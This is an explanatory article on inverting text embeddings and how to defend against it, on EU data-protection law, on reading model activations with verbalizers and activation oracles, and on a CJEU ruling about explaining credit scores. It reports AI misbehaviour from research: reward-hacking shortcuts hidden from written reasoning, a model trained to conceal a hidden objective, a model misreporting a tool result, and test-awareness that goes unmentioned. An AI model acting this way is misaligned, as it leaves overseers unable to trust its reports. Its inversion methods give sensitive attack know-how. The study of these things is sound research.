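Anyone with access to an embedding model can turn a text into a vector, but no formula reverses the process, and there are too many possible texts to try them all. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) introduced vec2text, a method that trains a language model to narrow the search. The model first guesses a text from the target vector, and the program embeds that guess. The model then receives both vectors, the difference between them and the guess, and writes a better guess. A cosine of 1 between the two vectors practically confirms that the guess is right, so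 an attacker can check the result without seeing the original.

One example was a sentence about Nabo Gass, a German painter and glass artist born in Ebingen on 25 August 1954. The first guess had the right name and country but the wrong town and date of birth, and gave his profession only as "artist". The cosine similarity between its embedding and the target embedding was 0.85. The second guess had the right profession and birth year, the third was missing only a comma, and the fourth matched the original exactly.

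Vec2text exactly recovered 92% of 32-token Wikipedia passages from embeddings made by GTR-base, an open model from 2021. It used 50 rounds of revision and a search that kept several candidates at each round. Without the wider search, it exactly recovered 41%. Accuracy also depended heavily on re-embedding the guesses. In a comparison after 50 rounds without the wider search, a version with this feedback got 52% of passages exactly right, while one trained without it got 4%. The method did almost as well starting from a string of random tokens as from a sensible first guess.

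Longer texts were harder to recover exactly. The rate fell to 8% for passages of about 81 tokens embedded with an OpenAI model, although most of the individual words were still right. Morris and colleagues also tested hospital notes cut to 32 tokens, in which other researchers had replaced the removed names with invented ones. Vec2text recovered 26% of the notes exactly and 89% of the full names, and a name alone can be enough for an attacker to learn who was a patient.

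Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, repeated the main test with the published inversion model and got 94%. They also found that vec2text works best on texts of the same length as those it was trained on. An inversion model trained on passages of up to 128 tokens recovered only 4.8% of 32-token passages, while Morris and colleagues had reported 60.9% for a model trained on passages of that shorter length. The same inversion model recovered 36% of the weak passwords and 4% of the strong ones in a sample from a leaked list. A password has little meaning, so the embeddings must have preserved some of its exact form.

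### Commercial embeddings in 2026

The 92% figure is for an old embedding model. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) trained vec2text on two commercial models, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed, and again on GTR-base. They tested 800 texts of 60 to 80 characters in each of five categories. The table gives the share of texts recovered exactly, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces.

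| Type of text | GTR-base | OpenAI | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 14.8% | 47.4% | 31.6% |
| General instructions | 11.1% | 24.5% | 18.5% |
| Paraphrased instructions | 8.1% | 19.8% | 12.6% |
| Wikipedia passages | 9.0% | 14.4% | 9.9% |
| Short code snippets | 6.0% | 9.8% | 7.0% |

The health-related texts were prompts that people might give a chatbot, selected by keywords such as "symptom" and "vaccine", not patient records. Elaasar and Lopes suggest that stock phrasing, such as "What are the symptoms of", may have made the texts easier to recover. They trained each inversion model only once, so the ranking of the embedding models might change with another run. With 800 texts, the margin of error on 47.4% is about 3.5 percentage points, but that doesn't include the variation between training runs.

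They also ran no control with shuffled or missing embeddings, which would show how much text an inversion model can reproduce just from the patterns of English it learned in training. This matters for their partial similarity scores, which were high for all the prose. It matters less for the exact matches, because a program without the vectors could hardly reproduce hundreds of different prompts word for word.

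GTR-base scored 92% on Wikipedia passages in the first study and 9% in the second, but the embedding model was the same, so the drop does not show that embeddings have become safer since 2023. The later study allowed at most five rounds and kept only one candidate. It also trained the inversion models on web passages of up to 128 tokens and tested them on much shorter texts from other sources, whereas the original study trained and tested on Wikipedia passages of the same length. The later study's looser matching rule, though, would have raised its scores slightly. Elaasar and Lopes say that their study is not a replication of the 92% result and does not set an upper limit on what an attacker could recover.

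### Attackers who know less

Vec2text needs millions of texts paired with their embeddings, and a new inversion model for each embedding model. Later methods need less, but they usually recover the gist of a text rather than its wording.

*Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) removed the need to train a separate inversion model for each embedding model. An ordinary language model generates possible continuations of a text, and the program keeps those whose embeddings are closest to the target. A second model, which needs training only once, then corrects the result. The method still has to query the embedding model. In a test on emails from the energy company Enron, GPT-4 classified more than 80% of the reconstructions as leaking at least some information about the original. That is a low bar, but one reconstruction did reveal an employee's promotion.

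In *ALGEN* (Chen, Xu and Bjerva, 2025), the attacker has about 1,000 texts with their embeddings from the victim's model. The attacker embeds the same texts with another model and calculates the linear transformation that best maps the victim's vectors onto the attacker's. A text generator trained on vectors from the attacker's model can then decode the victim's other vectors. On a measure of shared word sequences that runs from 0 to 100, reconstructions from two OpenAI models scored about 41. The generator scored only 54 on vectors from the attacker's model, so the mapping lost fairly little. Chen and colleagues also write that a single leaked text is enough for a partly successful attack, but the score then was 10, and random vectors scored 7.

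Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, assumed an attacker who has only vectors, without the texts or access to the model that made them. Different embedding models give the same text different coordinates, but they tend to agree roughly on which texts are alike. Both can be true because, for example, rotating a set of vectors changes their coordinates but not the cosines between them. Jha and colleagues trained a translator between the unknown vectors and those of a familiar model, so that the translated vectors would look like the familiar model's own, keep their distances from one another, and return to their starting point when translated back.

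For many pairs of models, the nearest of 8,192 candidates to a translated vector was the right one more than 90% of the time. On medical records, the rate for models of different designs ranged from 1% to 60%. The translator did badly with 10,000 vectors but almost as well with 50,000 as with a million. For the best pair of models, GPT-4o judged that text reconstructed from the translated vectors revealed something about 80% of 50 Enron emails. The reconstructions were rough, and an email about an expense report awaiting approval came back as a remark about an upcoming expense statement.

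An attacker may also be able to identify which embedding model a service uses. Raelijohn and colleagues did this with an output test. They sent queries to a search system and noted which documents it returned. If the system returns documents 1, 2 and 3, and a candidate model returns 1, 2 and 4 for the same query, they can rule out that model. The test works only if the document collection is public and the right model is on the attacker's list. Keeping the model's name secret is therefore weak protection for many services, though the attacker still needs to obtain the vectors.

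### Defences and what they cost

The simplest defence is to add random noise to each vector before storing it. Morris and colleagues measured how the noise affected search quality (scored from 0 to 1) and the overlap between recovered and original text (scored from 0 to 100).

| Noise level | Search quality | Overlap with the original text |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.302 | 80.4 |
| 0.001 | 0.302 | 72.3 |
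| 0.01 | 0.296 | 10.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.1 |

Adding noise to the vectors at a level of 0.01 reduces search quality by only 2% and ruins the reconstructions made by Morris and colleagues' inversion model, while ten times as much noise makes the search useless. But Morris and colleagues had trained their model on clean vectors, and they warned that training on noisy ones might help. Zhang and colleagues later reported that their method still works at 0.01, which means that much of the information remains in the vectors at that noise level.

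Seputis and colleagues tested rounding, which stores each coordinate as one of 256 values. It had almost no effect on search quality in five collections. The overlap score fell from 59 to 19 on a collection of debate arguments, but only from 36 to 27 on short questions from the website Quora. Their inversion model was not trained on rounded vectors, so this defence, like noise, may be weaker against a model that was trained on the altered vectors.

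Another proposed defence is to multiply all the vectors by a secret number. Feng, Ma and colleagues point out in *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) that an attacker can undo this by dividing each vector by its length, as cosine similarity does anyway. *Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks* (2026) reports a more selective method that cut leakage on a dataset of sentence pairs from 60% to 19%, but the vectors' score on their intended task fell from 74% to 65%. Chen and colleagues tried several established defences against their own attack, and none worked.

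Feng and colleagues use a language model to write questions that the document could answer, then store the vectors of those questions instead of the document's own vector. A search still finds the document if the user asks something similar, while an attacker who inverts a vector gets only a question. Attackers could still recover about 27% of the document's words on average, or 34% when they knew how the defence worked. Search quality remained close to that of an unprotected system. However, a recovered question can itself reveal information. For example, "When will the merger be announced?" reveals that there is a merger.

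Deleting a record may not remove its vector. In *Ghost Vectors*, Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026) deleted 500 of 5,000 records from a ChromaDB database. The database stopped returning them, but all 500 vectors were still in its files. Many vector databases only mark records as deleted, because removing them would disturb the network of links that makes searching fast. Using vec2text on deleted entries from 98 Wikipedia biographies of living people, the researchers recovered 25.5% of the personal names and 46.4% of the places. On 100 real intensive-care notes full of shorthand, they recovered almost nothing. They propose encrypting the vectors and destroying the key when someone asks for deletion. This reduced recovery to zero in their tests, but it fails if the key survives. A key deleted from an ordinary database may also remain on the disk.

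### Unreadable to people, readable to models

Some researchers decode embeddings for benign reasons. Ondov, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *ctELM*, wanted to make them more transparent, and trained a language model to accept the vector of a clinical trial's abstract as part of a prompt. From that vector alone, the model can write a plain-language summary of the trial, and from two vectors it can list what the trials have in common. When Ondov and colleagues embedded its reconstructions of whole abstracts, their average cosine with the originals was 0.87, compared with 0.82 for the best version of vec2text they tried. A high cosine shows that a reconstruction is about the same things, though its wording may be quite different. (Other researchers have trained models to describe activations in sentences.)

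Information can also remain in numbers much closer to a model's answer. A language model produces its next word by scoring every token in its vocabulary. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues at Apple (2026) asked three models that process images for one-word answers to questions such as whether a picture contained a blue cylinder. They then trained probes on the scores behind each answer. A probe given only one model's top two scores identified the object's colour 16% of the time, barely above the 12% expected from guessing, but one given the top 30 to 40 was right 84% of the time.

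Some of the questions mentioned the colour, but the probes could also recover properties that the question left out, such as the object's size and, to some extent, the colours of background objects. The study shows that a service that returns a few dozen scores along with a "yes" can reveal details of a user's photo unrelated to the question. These are output scores rather than stored embeddings, so the study doesn't show that anyone can reconstruct the picture.

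An embedding's opacity depends on who or what reads it. A person sees 1,536 unlabelled numbers, while a model trained on enough texts and their vectors can learn which combinations of numbers go with which words. Unlike probing, inversion doesn't require choosing beforehand which property to look for. Failing to recover a name from a vector is weak evidence that the vector doesn't contain one, since a better method may later recover it from a copy of the same file.

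### Are embeddings personal data?

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, so data can be personal even if people cannot read it. Whether someone is identifiable depends on the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use to identify them, given the cost, time and available technology. An inversion method counts as one of these means if using it is realistic.

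The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, applied this test to AI models in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024. It said that whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous depends on the case. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data from it, directly or through queries, is insignificant. The opinion covers trained models rather than stored vectors, but the same reasoning should apply to embeddings. A model's weights are also numbers that no person can read, and the board did not accept this as a reason to call them anonymous.

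In September 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union held in *EDPS v SRB* that whether data are personal can depend on who holds them. The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular, a Spanish bank. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. The court held that the comments related to their authors because they expressed their opinions. Coded data may be personal for the agency, which can link the codes to names, but not for a recipient that has no reasonable means of doing so. The case arose under the data protection rules for EU institutions, which define personal data in the same way as the GDPR.

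A company that stores both its customers' messages and the embeddings can easily connect them, so the embeddings are personal data for that company. Whether they are personal data for a hosting provider that has only the vectors is less clear. If the vectors come from a commercial model, the provider can usually query that model too. Elaasar and Lopes needed about two and a half days on five graphics cards to train their inversion models for OpenAI's embeddings, which is a modest expense for a cloud company. A provider would therefore struggle to argue that nobody could reasonably recover a name from short messages. It would have a better case for long documents that mention people only in passing. It could also cite the court's earlier rulings that a means of identifying someone does not count if it is illegal or takes disproportionate effort.

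The customer has duties either way. In the same judgment, the court considered an organisation's duty to tell people who will receive their data. It held that the organisation must assess this duty from its own point of view, at the time it collects the data. By that logic, a company should disclose that it sends embeddings to a provider even if the provider cannot identify anyone. People can also ask to have their personal data erased. Chakraborttii and colleagues argue that hiding a vector from search results does not satisfy such a request, though this is their reading of the law and not a court's.

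In November 2025, the European Commission proposed writing a version of this relative approach into the GDPR's definition of personal data, as part of its Digital Omnibus package. Information would not be personal data for an organisation that has no reasonably likely means of identifying the person, even if a later recipient might have them. The European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor objected in February 2026 that this went beyond the court's case law and would narrow the protection. Such a change needs approval from the European Parliament and the Council, and until one takes effect, the existing definition applies as the court has interpreted it. Even under the Commission's wording, a hosting provider would have to consider what it could itself recover from the vectors, so easier inversion would still make it harder to call the vectors anonymous.

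## Translating a language model's internal vectors into sentences

Inversion recovers the text that a vector was computed from. A chatbot user already has the text, and usually wants to know how the model interpreted it. The simplest approach is to read the reasoning that many models write before they answer. But this reasoning is also an output, and training can change what a model writes about its behaviour without improving the behaviour.

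*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run that penalised a model for shortcuts, or ways of scoring well without doing the task as intended. Google mistakenly applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning as well, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any production model. Signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common, while terms related to cheating became 61% rarer in the reasoning, so anyone who relied on the written reasoning would have concluded that the model was cheating less. If the number of shortcuts also grew by 26%, the model took about four times as many unmentioned shortcuts at the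 end as at the start. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the grader, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop.

The model's activations might still have encoded information that its reasoning left out. A probe detects only what researchers thought to look for, so several groups have trained language models to describe activations in sentences.

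### Describing an activation and rebuilding it

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) describes training language models in pairs. Both models in a pair start as copies of the model under study. A program records that model's activation at one token, typically in a layer about two-thirds of the way through. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives a prompt that asks it to describe a vector, with the activation in place of one token's embedding, and writes a few short paragraphs. The second copy, the reconstructor, has to reproduce the activation from that description alone. Nobody has to supply correct descriptions for training, because the reconstruction is compared with the original activation.

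The training objective, or loss, is the average of

‖h − ĥ‖²

where h is the activation and ĥ is the reconstructor's version of it. The researchers scale every activation to length 1. If h is (0.8, 0.6) and ĥ is (0.6, 0.8), the error is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. Whether that is good depends on how much activations differ from one another, so they report the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − average error ÷ average squared distance of activations from their mean

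If the average error is 0.08 and the average squared distance from the mean activation is 0.4, the fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 0.8. Always guessing the mean activation gives 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. The pairs in the paper reached 0.6 to 0.8.

Training adjusts the reconstructor's weights directly to reduce the error. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement, which makes descriptions that lead to smaller errors more likely. The loss doesn't require these descriptions to be in readable English, so the researchers first trained both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" where a text breaks off. This stage alone gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. In early experiments without it, some verbalizers drifted into garbled text even as their FVE rose.

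Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the descriptions also became more informative during training. They used cases where they knew what an activation should encode, such as a user's occupation when the model could infer it from the conversation. Scores improved for all three Claude models they tested, though sometimes only slightly. On one classification task, the score for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%.

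The method takes a lot of compute because it generates a description of about 500 tokens for each activation. Describing every token is therefore impractical for transcripts longer than about ten thousand tokens.

### A rabbit, a mouse and a reward

In one example, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet, about someone who saw a carrot and "had to grab it". Opus wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". The description of its activation at the line break, before it had written any of the second line, mentioned a rabbit. The description also contained fragments of verse that were not in the prompt.

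A description may mention information that the model encodes but doesn't use, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether changing that information would change the rhyme. They replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese" in the description, and ran the original and edited versions through the reconstructor. They then added a scaled copy of the difference between the two resulting vectors to Opus's activation at the line break. Adding only the difference preserves any information in the activation that the description missed.

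With a strong enough intervention, no lines ended in "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But it worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd, such as one about hunger like "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with the reconstructor's edited version did not change Opus's behaviour.

Since the edited description contained "mouse", the added vector might just have made that word more likely. In a further experiment that avoided this problem, the user asked for a random odd number, while the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, made a vector from the difference as before, and added it at a single token. Odd answers became much more common, and a random vector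 had less effect. This is better evidence that Opus used the information in the description, because the edit didn't mention odd numbers. But small changes to the prompt altered how often Opus gave even numbers, and the behaviour did not seem to replicate on the public version of the model.

### Replies in Russian

Anthropic used the method in its audit of Opus 4.6 before release. Early training versions sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. One prompt that got a Russian reply mentioned vodka, but the descriptions referred to Russian before that word appeared. The model still replied in Russian after the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In all five conversations they examined, each with a switch to a different language, the descriptions mentioned the coming language well before the switch and almost never mentioned other foreign languages.

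The model seemed to be guessing the user's native language from slight and misleading cues. The researchers suspected that it had learned this from conversations whose prompts had been translated into English but whose responses had not. They searched the training data and found matching examples. Nobody would likely have trained a probe for this beforehand, because the idea that the model took these users for Russian speakers came from the descriptions.

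In another case from the audit, the researchers rigged a calculator tool to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. Opus used the tool but reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool, and a separate method for tracing influences inside the model supported this. The descriptions mentioned deception only at the point where Opus reported its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the conflict but had not planned to deceive.

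The descriptions can also help people judge how far to trust output tests. A model may behave better when it recognises a safety test, and it may do so without mentioning the test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response as showing awareness if any of the 50 descriptions indicated a test. They found awareness in more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations. On 7 of those 10, the model never mentioned a test in writing. They also found awareness in 2 of 50 ordinary coding conversations, both about designing evaluations.

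Nobody can directly observe whether a model believes it is being tested, so the researchers checked whether the measure moved in the expected direction. It rose when they steered the model's activations towards a test setting, and it fell or stayed the same when they made prompts more realistic. They do not treat the percentages as estimates of what the model believes, because the threshold of at least one token in 50 is arbitrary. On a test that tempts the model to blackmail an engineer, the descriptions showed less awareness than the model's own writing, apparently because the 50 tokens taken from a very long response often missed the relevant passage.

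### Asking an activation a question

An activation oracle answers a researcher's question about an activation, whereas a verbalizer determines what its own description mentions. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues trained such oracles on about a million examples with known answers. Some were questions about instructions that a model had received, others were yes-or-no questions about a text, and the rest required the oracle to predict the words before or after the activation.

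Researchers tested the oracles on models that others had trained to keep secrets. In one test, based on the party game Taboo, a model gives hints about a word that it must never name. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. For secret instructions in a prompt, the figures were 59% and 52%.

Black-box methods sometimes did as well as the oracles or better. The strongest one made the model continue a text that began with words such as "The secret is", and the oracles matched or beat it on only two of the three kinds of secret. Karvonen and colleagues also found that simple prompting worked well for detecting when a model had made something up, so reading activations may not be worth the trouble for that purpose.

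If a researcher asks whether the model thinks the user is Russian, the oracle can guess a plausible answer from the question alone, without using the activation. Karvonen and colleagues report that their oracles often guess wrong and rarely express uncertainty. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, simple rewordings of a question changed the scores by up to 10 percentage points.

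### Auditing a hidden objective with different access

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and had four teams try to discover it. The researchers first trained the model on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 flaws in reward models, the systems that score a chatbot's answers during training. The documents claimed that reward models gave higher scores to recipes that included chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to exploit 47 of the flaws and to conceal that it was doing so.

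Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth had only black-box access and did not find it. The extra access helped, but reading activations may not have been necessary, because the successful teams could also search the training data.

Trenton Bricken and colleagues later gave the task to AI agents that could use a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into recurring components. Researchers label each component by looking at the texts where it is active. The agents succeeded only when the autoencoder had been trained on the invented documents, so it may have worked mainly as a complicated way to search those documents.

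Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a similar audit with a different agent and trained their verbalizer without the documents. Agents that could only talk to the model and read descriptions of its activations were able to find the root cause. Typically, an agent asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate, and found descriptions of it as a known bias of reward models. A sparse autoencoder trained on the same general data did not reliably help. It had a component for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea that connected the chocolate with the model's other behaviors.

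Agents that could search the first stage of the training data, which contained the documents, barely needed the descriptions. They usually searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford study almost at once. Agents that could search all the training data did worse because they expected the problem to come from the later stages and looked there, but the descriptions helped them.

The results also depended on the layer. A verbalizer for a later layer often described individual biases but not the concept of reward-model bias. Someone who tried only that layer might have concluded that the model did not represent the reason for its behavior.

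### Comparing a model before and after training

An auditor with both the original and the fine-tuned version of a model can subtract the original's activations from the fine-tuned version's. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) did this for the first five tokens of 10,000 random texts and averaged the results. Suppose fine-tuning on cake recipes adds about (0, 2) to every activation. A text about football that gave (4, 3) in the original model now gives about (4, 5). Subtracting removes what the football text contributed and leaves about (0, 2), the trace of the recipes.

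The researchers turned each difference into words by listing the tokens most closely associated with it. They also added it to the model's activations and read what the model wrote. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the tokens included "culinary", and adding the difference made the model answer unrelated requests with something like a recipe.

An agent based on GPT-5 received this evidence and had to work out what each of 33 models had been trained to do. Another model graded its answers from 1 to 5. In most cases, a grade of 2 required identifying the general subject, and higher grades required specific details.

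| Agent's evidence | Prompts it could send | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Conversation only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

Minder and colleagues warn that these models were unusually easy to read. Every training example was about the same narrow subject, so a model could improve its predictions by always encoding that subject. When they mixed in an equal amount of unrelated text, the agents' average grade fell to 2 or below. Ordinary chat training left little or no trace. An auditor of a commercial chatbot should therefore expect a much smaller advantage than the table suggests.

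Karvonen and colleagues' results support this. They compared their oracle with Minder and colleagues' method on six models whose training data was half ordinary conversations. Both methods averaged about 2 out of 5, only slightly better than prompting.

Verbalizers can also describe differences between activations, although they are trained only on single activations. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) recovered the secret word from most of the Taboo models they tested. On models trained to give harmful advice, their approach did better than a black-box method but worse than the best methods for comparing models.

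They also returned to the word arithmetic of 2013, using activations instead of word vectors. They computed king − man + woman and thousands of similar combinations, and had a verbalizer describe each result. At the best position, 80% to 87% of the descriptions contained the expected word, and almost none contained the subtracted word. No rule excluded the input words, but a description can contain several words, and the added words often appeared too. In cases where descriptions of the third word's activation alone never contained the expected word, it still appeared in 77% to 82% of descriptions of the combination. The verbalizer was thus responding to the combination, though as a language model it might have completed the analogy itself.

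### Invented details

Verbalizers often make things up. In one example, the description produced for a text about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the text did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about themes were right more often than claims about names or quotations. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were also more reliable. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, even as reconstruction improved.

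The reconstructor is only a weak check on whether a description is accurate. Deleting a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the effect varied too much to show whether any single claim was true. The researchers advise reading descriptions for repeated themes and confirming anything important by another method.

Researchers could measure these errors because they had the text. Nobody has a similar record of what the model was processing, so a claim that the model "suspects a test" is much harder to check than a claim about a chronicle. A reader who finds that a verbalizer invents quotations has reason to doubt its other claims.

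### Knowledge from the input or the describing model

Even an accurate description may reveal nothing beyond the model's input, because a verbalizer could recover the input from the activation, as in text inversion, and then comment on it. Millicent Li and colleagues raised this objection in 2025. They trained models on facts about fictional people, then collected activations from prompts that contained only a person's name. The verbalizers they tested did little better than chance at stating the facts.

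Karvonen and colleagues built their own version of this test. Their oracles answered correctly about 14% of the time for open models, compared with about 5% for untrained oracles, and 35% of the time for Claude Haiku 3.5. The facts were not in the prompt, so the oracles must have done more than recover the prompt. But the models answered more than 80% of open-ended questions about these people correctly, so the oracles missed most of the facts the models could give. Karvonen and colleagues reply that the activations may not encode the facts robustly. On a related dataset, even probes were right only 25% of the time.

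Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their descriptions sometimes quote the input. They point out that a description of fewer than 500 tokens cannot reproduce all of a longer conversation, though it could reproduce the part that matters.

It is harder to rule out that a description comes from information already in the verbalizer. In the hidden-objective audit, the verbalizer started as a copy of the suspect model, so its weights already contained information about the Oxford study. When a description named the study, that information could have come from those weights instead of the activation. An auditor might not mind, since the suspect model contained the same information. But this possibility makes the description weak evidence that the suspect model was using the study when it added chocolate to a recipe.

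Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that a verbalizer could infer things that the activation does not encode. They suspect the verbalizer has less opportunity to do so than a model answering a follow-up question, because it receives one activation instead of the whole conversation. They also expect it to be more honest, since training rewards it for describing the activation fully, even if the original model would have lied.

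### An oracle with a blind spot

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that training an oracle on activations from the model under investigation can make it worse, although one might expect this to help. They trained versions of Qwen3 8B to hide words such as "leaf" and "moon", then trained oracles on those versions' activations. In the clearest case, they got the following results.

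| Model whose activations the oracle learned from | Hidden word named exactly |
|---|---|
| Original model, with no hidden word | 94% |
| A model hiding a different word | 71% |
| A model hiding the same word | 35% |

Probes could still detect the word inside the failing oracles, so the information had reached them but was missing from their answers. Models that refused outright to discuss their secret were harder for every oracle, and the differences were smaller for these models. An auditor who customised an oracle for a suspicious model could thus make the oracle less likely to reveal a secret, so finding nothing would be poor evidence that the model had no secret.

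### Good reconstruction and false descriptions

A high FVE does not guarantee that the descriptions are true. Suppose a verbalizer writes "Korean" whenever an activation encodes Russian, and "Russian" whenever it encodes Korean. If the reconstructor has learned the same swap, it rebuilds every activation as well as it would without the swap, but a human reader draws the wrong conclusion each time. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves that no reconstruction score can detect a consistent relabelling of this kind.

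Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for private codes by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so the pairs were probably not hiding much information in the exact wording. But these tests would not detect a code that swapped "Korean" and "Russian". Denamganaï also cites an experiment in which researchers started a verbalizer off with implausible claims. That verbalizer reached nearly the same reconstruction score as the standard version, though it made only about a tenth as many plausible claims.

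Denamganaï therefore tested whether the descriptions help a reader tell true accounts from false ones. For each of about 95 conversations per model, a program wrote a true account and several rivals that each changed one or two claims. Another language model, acting as the reader, then ranked the accounts using either the description of an activation or the conversation itself. The score is the reader's improvement over a control with shuffled evidence, divided by the largest improvement possible. If a reader scores 0.40 with shuffled evidence and 0.55 with real evidence, the gain is 0.15/0.60 = 25%.

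The conversation gave a gain of 92% to 100%, while the descriptions gave 12% for Qwen2.5 7B and about 25% for Gemma 3 12B. An activation oracle's answers did little better, at 19%. The descriptions were much more useful for identifying which conversation an account belonged to, as one would expect if they capture the theme but get the details wrong.

Denamganaï also tested whether the descriptions reveal something that a reader couldn't learn from the conversation itself. The models answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint in the prompt, to determine whether the hint had caused the answer. A linear probe could detect the hint's influence in the activations. The verbalizers never mentioned the hint, and language models that read their descriptions could detect little of its influence. Both models are small and the verbalizers are publicly released ones, so Anthropic's own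 may do better. Still, a simple probe may be the better tool for a question chosen in advance.

Verbalizers are more useful when nobody yet knows what to ask. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest using the descriptions to generate hypotheses and testing them with other methods that may take more resources. They also plan to use the descriptions in pre-release audits to check whether a model recognises that it is being tested without mentioning this.

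A verbalizer's description is the output of a neural network whose own activations are as unreadable as those it describes. The description therefore needs the same kinds of checks as any other output, such as testing the verbalizer on cases with known answers and comparing its descriptions with what a reader could learn from the conversation alone. The explanation for the Russian replies is convincing largely because the researchers found the faulty training examples, which anyone with access to the data could check without using the verbalizer.

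## A refused phone contract and the right to an explanation

The people who translated Claude's activations into sentences worked for the company that built the model, but a customer turned down because of a computed score usually sees only the refusal. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, ruled on what such a customer can demand to know.

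### Ten euros a month

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused to sign or extend a €10-a-month contract with a customer whom the judgment calls CK. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B), which had found her not creditworthy enough.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered D&B to give her the "meaningful information about the logic involved" that the GDPR requires for automated decisions. D&B went to court, arguing that it had a trade secret to protect and did not have to tell her more than it already had. It had told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It had also sent her a score that indicated very good credit, which is hard to reconcile with the refusal of a ten-euro contract.

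An Austrian court ruled against D&B in October 2019, but CK still got no explanation. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that D&B had done enough, although the company had sent her nothing new.

CK sued again, and this time the court appointed an expert to determine what D&B had to disclose. The expert listed the personal data used in the score (such as date of birth, address and sex), the mathematical formula, the value D&B had given CK for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. So that CK could check this information, D&B would also have to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. Those scores would let CK test the formula by its outputs, because a formula that doesn't reproduce other people's scores can't be the one D&B used. The Vienna court then asked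 the Court of Justice of the European Union how much of this the GDPR required.

### Why a formula is not an explanation

The Court held that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. It reasoned that the purpose of this right is to help people contest a fully automated decision and give their own view of it. The GDPR lets them do both, but they can hardly do so without understanding the reasons for the decision.

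For the same reason, a company can't meet the duty by disclosing its algorithm. The Court found that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step was concise and intelligible enough. D&B had to explain in plain language which of CK's data it had used and how, however complex the calculation was. The Court added that, for profiling of this kind, the Austrian judges could accept a statement of how far different personal data would have changed the result. It left that decision to them, so such a statement may not be enough in every case.

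The Court also dealt with the contradictory score. If D&B's actual profiling had produced a different result from the one it sent CK, D&B had to explain the difference and could not simply describe some other calculation.

A company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must show it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides. An Austrian law that generally denied people access to trade secrets was incompatible with this requirement. D&B therefore can't decide on its own to withhold the formula from CK, though the authority or court may still allow it to.

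### One refusal, four explanations

The expert asked for a value and a range for each factor, which suggests that the score came from something like an ordinary points table, and the judgment doesn't mention learned vectors. But the same standard applies to a company that scores customers by their embeddings, and such a company will find it harder to meet. The expert's list would come close to answering CK's question if the score came from a points table, but for an embedding it would give her several hundred coordinates and the weights that multiply them.

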